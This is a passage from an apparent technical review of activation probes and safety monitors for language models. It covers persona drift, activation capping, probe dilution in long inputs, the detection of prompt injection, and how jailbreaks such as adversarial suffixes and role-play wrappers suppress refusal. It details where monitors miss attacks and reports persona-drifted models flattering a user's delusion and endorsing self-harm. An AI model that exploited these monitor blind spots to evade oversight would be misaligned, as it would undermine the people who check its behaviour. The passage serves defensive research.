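Some other directions keep their meaning for longer. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity by comparing conversations whose instructions put the model at opposite extremes of each concept. From turn 2 to turn 10, the probes separated the extremes in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly in 31. The separation for interest shrank from 3.2 standard deviations at the first turn to 2.4 afterwards. Scores also drifted, with wellbeing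 falling by 0.63 standard deviations over ten turns, mostly between the first and second. Because the probes still ranked the extremes correctly in these conversations, this drift is a milder problem than a reversal, and a new threshold can fix it.

### A push that reverses

The effect of steering can also reverse. Steering that makes Gemma say "yes" more often with no preceding text makes it say "yes" less often after the chakra role-play, though not after the consciousness conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had to intervene before the answer, so they steered with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the reply. This direction predicts whether the correct answer to a question is "yes", and its fitting data again included opposite-day examples.

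A developer who had tested the intervention only on the consciousness conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in long conversations.

This experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction from the earlier tests controls anything, because that direction came from the answer token, where the state plays a different role.

### A gauge of distance from the assistant

If role-play causes the flips, it would help to know when a model has left its usual role. Lu and colleagues built a direction to track this, the *Assistant Axis*, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

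They began with 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged whether each reply fully adopted the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens of the replies that did. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model as itself, some with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself" and some with no system prompt. The axis at a given layer is

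$$a = \bar{x}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{x}_r,$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{default}}$ is the average state of the default assistant, $\bar{x}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles that yielded enough replies. A high projection means that the model resembles its default self.

Any set of roles would produce some such difference, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the main directions in which the roles differ. The strongest was close to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The default assistant was almost at one extreme along this direction and near the middle along the others. Consultants and reviewers were close to the assistant, and ghosts and bards were far away.

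Steering supports the axis's name, since pushing the models away from the assistant made them more likely to adopt another persona, and Qwen began to invent a birthplace and years of professional experience. Pushing Llama and Gemma further produced mystical, theatrical prose. The chakra role-play ends in a roughly similar style, although Lampinen and colleagues didn't measure its position on this axis.

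To see which conversations move a model, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas for every combination of model and simulated user. Coding and writing help kept the models in the assistant's range. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away from it, which the researchers call *persona drift*.

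The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest user message, rather than on drift that builds up over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Messages that disclosed distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved it away. The history still matters indirectly, since each user message also depends on the conversation so far. The quick response to a single message resembles the swings in Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument.

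The result for coding may not extend to long sessions where a model works as an agent. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in how they described themselves and their tone. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier part of the session didn't reliably undo the drift, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the models' usual manner. These are changes in behaviour, so we can't infer from them where the models were on the Assistant Axis.

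### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also use the axis to hold a model in place. *Activation capping* sets a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection onto the axis and intervenes only when the state $h$ falls below it:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis scaled to length one. If $\tau$ is 2 and the projection is 3, nothing changes. If the projection is −1, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3 units along $v$ to bring the projection up to 2. Despite its name, the method sets a floor.

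They set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 replies, both in and out of character. They found they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once: layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama. They applied the cap at every token.

On 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the work gives roughly 50%. Capping didn't reduce performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without intervention, the persona prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, so the results may look better than they would on new tests.

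They then replayed several worrying conversations, giving the capped models the same user messages. In one, a user came to believe they had awakened an AI. The uncapped Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged. In another, the uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped version recognised signs of serious distress.

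Like other directions, the cap depends on its calibration. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so noise explains only a small part of the difference between the Swahili and English axes. English was the only language in which the average default state lay above the English threshold. In the other 30, the cap would alter ordinary replies from a model that hadn't drifted.

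Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translations that no human had checked. When they steered the model away from the assistant, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. The English direction transferred to other languages better than the threshold for detecting drift did. Someone measuring drift in Swahili needs a Swahili baseline, because otherwise the default assistant will appear to have drifted.

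### What distance does not tell you

Unlike a truth or harmfulness probe, the Assistant Axis gives a monitor a warning when the model is no longer in the state in which researchers fitted the probe. Danilov and colleagues use a similar axis in this limited way, as a measuring scale and not as a unique direction for the assistant. A low reading is a reason to recheck other directions, but it isn't evidence that they have failed.

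A position on the axis doesn't identify which character has replaced the assistant. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second, using 2,750 different first turns. The first turn's position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful replies, with an absolute value between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful help more often. A truth direction could likewise keep its meaning under one of these roles and lose it under the other.

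A monitor also can't use distance to predict which questions the factuality direction will fail on. At the end of the chakra role-play, the model has one position on the axis, yet the direction works on vacuum questions and fails on chakra questions. But the question itself might move the model along the axis. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen started out as an information broker for insider traders, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the assistant's range. It then refused a question about fake passports in half of the attempts. Perhaps a science question similarly returns the model to the assistant persona and the assistant's view of the facts, while a chakra question keeps it in the role of the god. Measuring the model's position on the axis after each kind of question would test this.

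### Why did the forced-opposite probe hold up?

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on examples in which the model had been ordered to give the wrong answer, and it kept separating truth from falsehood under 15 personas. The opposite-day training follows nearly the same idea, but the resulting direction reversed. The model can't be the whole explanation, because both studies include Gemma 3 27B. On that model the forced-opposite probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 in both persona tests. The studies differ in many other ways:

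| | Forced-opposite probe | Opposite-day probe |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the character | A short system prompt | Several turns of dialogue |
| Earlier claims in the character's voice | None | Many |
| Test questions | Settled facts that the assistant gets right | Topic questions that the assistant got right 78–86% of the time |
| Form of the answer | A short sentence | "Yes" or "No" |
| Token | The end-of-turn marker | The answer itself |
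| Fitting data | Cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, with orders to say only "Yes" or only "No" | Science and identity questions, with one opposite-day script |
| Measure | AUROC | Margin |
| Breadth | 15 personas, 1,486 questions | Two main conversations |

The measures are unlikely to account for the disagreement, because the individual scores in the conversations show a plain inversion.

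The choice of questions could matter a great deal. Von Klinski and colleagues tested firm facts that the persona denies, such as the shape of the Earth. Lampinen and colleagues tested firm facts that the conversation ignores, and less firm ones that it contradicts. Readings flipped only for the last kind. Neither study tested firm facts that a long conversation contradicts, so the lack of firmness may be what makes a reading easy to reverse. Kozlowski and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since political personas moved truth scores far more on contested claims than on plain facts. The questions about chakras weaken it a little, because their right answers are less open to dispute, but Gemma was least sure of those answers from the start.

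The other strong candidate is the model's own earlier claims. The stories suggest that false content has less effect when it isn't in the model's own voice. This fits the small truth shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found under prompted personas, since a system prompt contains no earlier replies. In von Klinski and colleagues' quiz that rewards wrong answers, the forced-opposite probe still ranks every pair correctly on Gemma 3, even after the model has given a long run of wrong answers. That need not count against this idea, because the quiz prints the correct answer beside each question, which makes it a game, like opposite day, in which nobody means the false answers. The model does appear to mean its false claims in the chakra role-play.

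Token position is the easiest difference to test. Under personas, von Klinski and colleagues' probe improved more from being moved to the end-of-turn marker than from the forced-opposite examples. Position also mattered in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025). Truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably. Lampinen and colleagues read the state at the lie itself, so distance from the lie can't explain the flips they found. A neutral marker after the answer might still carry less of the character's view than the word "Yes" does.

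Von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work. Running their probe on the chakra role-play, at both the end-of-turn marker and the answer, would distinguish between several of these explanations. If the probe worked at the marker but failed at the answer, the flips would be due largely to which token the researchers chose. A harder test would have the model argue for a flat Earth over many turns and then ask it about the Earth's shape. The probe still worked under the one-line flat-earther prompt, so if it reversed here, the long conversation would be the likely cause.

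## Reading a direction in long inputs

A probe scores one token at a time, but a monitor has to make one decision about a whole input, which may contain a million tokens. As inputs grow, the direction can change its meaning, as the factuality direction did when a conversation's content flipped it. Even if the direction keeps its meaning, the rule that combines the token scores can stop working.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the position of the extra text helps to tell these failures apart. A harmful request at the start of a prompt produces the same internal states with or without a code repository after it. If a probe catches the request alone but misses it when the repository follows, the problem is the rule for combining token scores. If the repository comes first, the request's internal states can change too, so a researcher has to compare the scores on the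 request's tokens with and without the repository.

### Dilution and false spikes

Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score +5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. Suppose also that one harmless token in 10,000 scores +5 by accident, independently of the others. The first two columns of results ignore these accidents:

| Input length in tokens | Mean score with the request | Maximum score with the request | Harmless inputs that the maximum flags |
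|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2 | +5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −0.88 | +5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | +5 | 63% |

The mean falls below zero once the input is longer than 120 tokens, even though the request has not changed, an effect called *dilution*. A lower threshold would hardly help. At 10,000 tokens the harmful input averages −0.988 and a harmless one −1, and ordinary variation between inputs would hide a difference that small.

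Taking the maximum probe score across tokens avoids dilution, but a false spike on any one token can then cause a false alarm. To flag only 1% of harmless 10,000-token inputs, the probe would need a false spike rate of about one in a million tokens.

A compromise is to average the scores in every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keep the highest average. The request still scores +5, while a lone false spike scores only −0.4. A false alarm would need two spikes in the same window, which would happen in about 0.1% of harmless 10,000-token inputs. Real spikes probably cluster, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so false alarms would be more common in practice. The rule also misses harmful tokens spread thinly through the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in Anthropic's misuse probes, which worked best with windows of about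 16 tokens and got worse with much shorter or longer ones.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how averaging over tokens can dilute a signal. For each claim, it takes a difference between internal states. The average of this difference over all tokens equalled the last token's difference divided by the claim's length, because the other tokens contributed nothing. Reading only the last token raised AUROC by 0.022 for difference-of-means probes, with the largest gain on a dataset of long claims, but did not change it for logistic probes.

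### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes use the internal states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, all short except 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers also chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

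In the long tests, code repositories surrounded the requests. Attacks came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

They compared several ways of combining token scores:

- The *mean* adds up the scores and divides by the number of tokens.
- The *running average* gives half the weight to the current token's score and half to the previous average. The input's score is the highest value that this average reaches.
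- *Attention* gives each token a learned weight and takes the weighted average of the scores. The probe does this with several sets of weights, called heads, and adds the results.
- The *maximum* keeps the single highest token score for each head and adds these up.
- *Rolling attention* takes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

The first two rules use linear scores, while the others first pass each token's state through a small neural network. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text:

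| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
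| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The first two rows are the most informative about the direction, because the probes had the same training and differed only in how they combined token scores. Replacing the mean with the running average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the token scores must still have responded to attacks in these very long inputs. The mean also missed nearly all the attacks placed at the start, where the later code can't have changed the internal states.

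The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks, so its learned weights did not solve dilution. The invented example suggests why. At 100 tokens, the average is above zero even with equal weights. To keep it above zero, each harmful token would need about 100 times the weight of an ordinary one at 10,000 tokens, and about 9,000 times at 900,000 tokens. Training on short prompts gives a probe no pressure to learn such extreme ratios. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe as triggering too often on long inputs, but in their results it triggers too rarely.

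Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much, partly because the internal states of million-token inputs don't fit in the memory of the training chips. Rolling attention did almost as well when trained on short inputs, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. Taking the maximum was less dependable: with 20 heads, it caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long inputs. Its results also varied widely with the random starting point of training, even though they trained every design 100 times and kept the version that did best on short validation prompts.

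The new designs didn't solve the shift to multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and gradually becomes malicious. Rolling attention missed 26.25% of these, about three times its rate on short attacks. The running average caught nearly all of them but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Rolling attention's ten-token window may be too small when an attack's purpose becomes clear only over several messages, although each token's state can contain information from earlier turns. The probes were trained on only 41 multi-turn attacks, so better data might help more than a better rule. Jailbreaks are the other shift that Kramár and colleagues consider unsolved. Rolling attention missed 42.46% of attacks rewritten as part of a story.

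### Matching the rule to the concept

Taking the mean over tokens works well when the evidence is spread across the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that attention, a related softmax-weighted average and the plain mean were the best ways to combine tokens when detecting high-stakes conversations, while reading only the last token consistently did poorly. The stakes often depend on the whole conversation, unlike a request for malware, which may take up one line.

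Attention probes don't always outperform mean probes, even on longer text. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes for harmful replies nearly matched mean probes on short replies but did substantially worse than mean probes on longer ones.

Using the maximum also relies on the direction meaning the same thing at every token. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with directions fitted at the last token of a text. Scoring every token and keeping the maximum was worse in all six combinations of model and concept, and lowered AUROC for truthfulness by up to 0.10. A direction can therefore become less reliable when it is applied to every token instead of one, even if the text is not long.

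### Dilution inside the model

A probe that reads only the last token doesn't combine scores across tokens, but the signal can still be diluted before the probe reads it, because the model's attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, found a similar effect in 15 guardrails, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They hid a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average detection fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When they repeated the harmful passage to fill the same length, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, and a smaller part came from length itself.

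In the six guardrails whose internals were examined, the deciding token's attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Giving these guardrails only the passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, while giving them an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%. A last-token probe may have the same weakness, but this experiment tested text classifiers, not probes.

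In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about probes. Their probe updates a small memory at every token. They trained it on about a million labelled *chunks*, each containing one request, action or explanation. They scored each chunk by its highest-scoring token, so harmless text elsewhere in a session can't lower the chunk's score through averaging.

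Detection by both probes and text classifiers declined as the number of preceding tokens grew. Changes in the model's internal states could explain the decline, but so could differences in content between early and late chunks. Only 29 sessions reached 128,000 preceding tokens, so the estimate for the longest contexts is imprecise.

False spikes were a smaller problem. Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a harder set of harmless sessions. At that setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens, and an attention probe flagged 1.62%.

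### The time assumption in sparse autoencoders

An SAE feature may be less reliable late in an input because of how the SAE learns. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard SAEs implicitly assume that features behave alike at every position. Training adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token separately, without comparing tokens. Minimising that sum is equivalent to finding the most probable feature strengths under the assumption

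$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ lists the strengths of all the features at token $t$, and $P(z_t)$ has the same form at every position. Under this assumption, the features active at one token provide no information about those at the next. The number of active features also has the same distribution at token 10 as at token 1,000.

Under this assumption, a feature can still stay active for a hundred tokens if the model's states require it. The limit on the number of active features is more restrictive, especially in SAEs where that limit is fixed.

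Lubana and colleagues tested the assumption on ordinary text in two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the models' internal states grew steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics throughout. The correlation between a state and earlier ones also depended on position. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's state.

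Earlier papers reported a sign of this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suggested that the model's states at those tokens contain more features. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that reconstruction error in the residual stream rose with position before levelling off.

If an SAE can use only 20 features to represent a state that varies in 50 ways, it has to leave something out. Lubana and colleagues prove that an accurate SAE limited to too few features per state must assign different sets of features to some neighbouring states. Someone monitoring a single feature could then see it switch off while the concept is still present.

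In stories, SAE features grouped tokens largely by the word itself, so occurrences of "and" clustered together wherever they appeared. Standard SAE features were also more similar to the quickly changing part of the model's states (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the slowly changing part (0.35–0.37).

Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each state in two:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}.$$

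An attention layer estimates the predictable part $x_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE encodes the remaining novel part $x_{n,t}$. The independence assumption now applies only to the novel part. The method reconstructed states about as well as standard SAEs, and its predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 with the slow part of the states. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. In chats, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

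Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel part may not be independent over time either. Their method also worked less well in a late layer of Llama, where the predictable part did not dominate. Their measurements describe the states as a whole, so they don't establish that any named feature changes its meaning.

### Features with different memories

Two other methods account for time when learning features. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves a group of features for high-level concepts and trains them to stay similar across nearby tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) object in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that this method and Temporal Feature Analysis both decide in advance which part of the representation should persist.

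In a first analysis of individual features in standard SAEs, later states remained further along a feature's direction than usual after the feature had been active. How long this lasted varied greatly between features. A projection onto the direction can therefore contain information that the feature's on-or-off reading misses.

Their SAE gives each feature $j$ a memory $m_j$ and learns how quickly it fades. At each token, the memory moves part of the way towards the feature's current activation $a_j$:

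$$m_j \leftarrow m_j + (1-\lambda_j)(a_j - m_j).$$

A feature with $\lambda_j = 0$ has no memory, while one with $\lambda_j$ near 1 changes slowly. The method adds about 16,000 parameters, compared with about a billion for the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis. Luo and colleagues also report better reconstruction than Temporal Feature Analysis with an equivalent budget.

They then tested whether features later in a transcript could still reveal a *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They used only failed attacks, so that harmful actions by the agent couldn't reveal the injection. They ran the transcripts through Gemma 2 2B and trained probes at the last token of the suspicious material. When they applied these probes unchanged up to 350 tokens later, the performance of those using standard SAE features fell towards chance. Probes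 using the slowest 1% of the new features remained better at detecting injections.

Luo and colleagues cap $\lambda_j$ at 0.999, so even these features lose half their stored strength in about 690 tokens without new activation. In an input as long as those given to Gemini, the signal would last only if later text kept reactivating the feature.

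## Testing harmfulness and refusal directions on jailbreak prompts

The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for long inputs still missed many of the cyberattack requests rewritten as part of a story. The rewriting changed how the requests were framed, so length can't explain these misses. The story may have kept the model from representing the request as harmful, leaving little for a probe to detect. Or the model may have represented the harm as usual, and the probe failed to detect it.

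A jailbreak may work because the model doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. A monitor that uses a harmfulness direction can catch the second kind of jailbreak, but will fail on the first, as the model does.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations can be called *missed harm* and *blocked refusal*. They make different predictions about the readings at the two token positions introduced earlier, the request's last token and the template's last token:

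| Prompt | Harmfulness at the request's last token | Refusal at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answered | low | low |
| Harmful request, refused | high | high |
| Successful jailbreak, missed harm | low | low |
| Successful jailbreak, blocked refusal | high | low |

Both explanations predict a low refusal reading, so only the harmfulness reading can distinguish them, and only if the harmfulness direction measures something other than refusal.

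The main evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal comes from Zhao and colleagues. They found that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the template tokens after the request, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens. To find out what each position encodes, they examined ordinary harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that models refused. At the request's last token, the activations for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, and the activations for the refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests. At the template's last token, the activations were instead closer to those for other requests that got the same response, whether an answer or a refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only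 about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show that the two directions play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No".

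The directions therefore have opposite effects on this question. The experiment is weaker evidence that steering towards refusal leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, because "No" is both the right answer about the cake and a typical word of refusal. When a reader of their forum post raised a related objection, Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They said it leads the model to produce words of refusal and may not represent a decision to decline. So even a small change in the question can change the direction's effect from a refusal to an ordinary answer.

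*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) finds a similar separation in diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its classifier takes the states at the positions where the answer will go and outputs a score from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.9984 when the model complied with a harmful request and 0.0079 when it refused a harmless one, the reverse of what a refusal detector would give. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.9171, so the separation wasn't complete.

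### Jailbreaks usually lower the refusal reading

The first close study of the refusal direction under a jailbreak used an *adversarial suffix*, a string of text, usually meaningless to people, that an automated search finds to prevent refusal. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the refusal reading was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random suffix, but it fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix.

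The eight attention heads (parallel units within an attention component) that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, their attention moved to the suffix and they contributed much less to the refusal direction. This partly explains how the suffix blocks refusal while the harmful text is still in the prompt, since the heads that would pass that text on attend elsewhere.

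That analysis covered one suffix and one small model, but later work tested more attacks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same fall at the last token, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) measured reductions of up to 83% across six kinds of jailbreak. *JailbreakLens* (2024), which tracked separate signals for refusal and agreement, found a partial exception. Its suffix attack didn't lower the refusal signal but raised the agreement signal from about −0.02 to 0.98. A monitor that checks only for a drop in the refusal signal could miss such a jailbreak.

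Zou and colleagues reported in *Representation Engineering* that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues noted that this contrasted with their own result. Both findings can be right if the first group measured a harm direction and the second a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Work on separating the two came a year later.

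### Evidence for blocked refusal

Zhao and colleagues applied their two readings to jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal reading was negative overall, meaning that the model's states at the chat template's last token were closer to those of answered requests than refused ones. The harmfulness reading stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak but not all. A detector built from the harmfulness reading flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had worked against Qwen2, so the model's internal states still indicated harmfulness for at least those prompts, even though it had answered them. Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, flagged 17.8%.

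*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that control the start of the model's answer. These attacks can't lower the harmfulness reading on the prompt, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prompt's internal states are identical with and without the attack. Yet the models complied 95–100% of the time under the strong version of the attack, so a strong harmfulness reading is not enough to produce refusal. This result doesn't show what happens to the reading when a jailbreak changes the prompt itself.

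The most careful test of this is in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026). They placed harmful requests inside role-play prompts, which they call wrappers. Because a wrapper's text could change the model's state whether or not the request is harmful, they also wrote a harmless counterpart for each request, with the same topic and form, and put it in the same wrapper. The difference between the two average states measures how strongly the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in that setting.

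Let $r$ be this difference for plain requests and $\delta$ the difference for wrapped ones. They measure how much of the original difference remains along its original direction:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the gap along the old direction is as large as before, and 0 means that there is no gap. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the states over the request's tokens, wherever the request appeared in the prompt, and separately over the template tokens that introduce the answer. The first average therefore still covers the request when more text follows it.

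In three models, when a jailbreak wrapper had overcome a refusal, late-layer values were 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused despite the wrapper, the value at the start of the answer was 0.26–0.30. The models kept most of their distinction between harmful and harmless at the request but lost most of it by the start of the answer, as we would expect if the wrapper blocks refusal.

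In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a standard system message and the wrapped ones did not, so some of the change could come from dropping that message. Gemma 2 9B avoids this problem because it doesn't accept system messages. Its values were close to the others, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the loss matters for behaviour. They added the missing difference, $r - \delta$, to the states at the start of the answer. With the best settings, this restored refusal on every wrapped request that had bypassed it. They chose and tested those settings on the same requests, so the 100% is an upper limit. In a separate experiment, they shifted the states to undo the effect of one part of the wrapper. This also restored some refusals, but in one version it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage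 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

The persona wasn't the main reason the wrappers worked. Adding it to the rest of the wrapper raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while other parts had effects of 38 points or more.

### Evidence for missed harm

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), the broadest comparison of jailbreaks, found evidence for the opposite view. It tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven chat models, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, it computed a *jailbreak vector*, the average difference between the model's states for the jailbreak and plain versions of the same requests.

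The types looked very different as text, but in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between their vectors was 0.49–0.66. The vectors also worked against one another. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a vector, usually one from another type, at every token. They then repeated this after removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still succeeded:

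| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In the first three models, the vectors worked much less well without their harmfulness component, though still better than random vectors. Restoring the model's representation of harmfulness therefore seems to be an important part of how the subtraction works. In MPT 7B, however, the vectors worked almost as well without that component.

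The harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction also fell for successful jailbreaks in most of the models. However, the jailbreak types with the largest falls weren't the most successful. A type based on poems produced one of the largest falls but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A type using a villainous character produced a smaller fall but succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen. Ball and colleagues conclude that a lower perception of harm is a shared mechanism but not the only one. They suggest that a model may sometimes recognise the harm without this triggering refusal, or that its tendency to follow instructions may override refusal.

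This is a weak test of whether a larger fall makes success more likely, because the average fall for each type came only from prompts that succeeded. Comparing successful and failed prompts of the same type would be more informative.

The reading that fell may also not have measured only harmfulness. Ball and colleagues checked their direction by showing that it makes models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction does that too. Because the end of an instruction can encode refusal, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens in the instruction. The harmfulness reading still fell, but by less in every model except MPT 7B. Part of the original fall may therefore have been a fall in refusal.

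Even a real fall in the harmfulness reading at one position doesn't mean that the information is gone. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks the reading across layers and trains a small classifier on features such as its slope and the layer where it first rises. On OLMo2 7B, the classifier detected jailbreak prompts with an F1 score of 98.4 out of 100, compared with 96.9 for the best separate guard model. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier may be picking up the style of jailbreak prompts as well as their harmfulness, but the result shows that the pattern across layers can be useful even when a single threshold fails to detect them.

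### The answer depends on the jailbreak

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted harmfulness and refusal directions on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured both directions on three kinds of successful jailbreak and found a different result for each.

They first compared the two directions at every layer. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20–28. A reading near layer 12 mixes harmfulness with refusal, so it can't be used to distinguish a model that failed to recognize harm from one that recognized it but was kept from refusing. Ball and colleagues used middle layers, which is another reason to suspect that their harmfulness readings contained some refusal.

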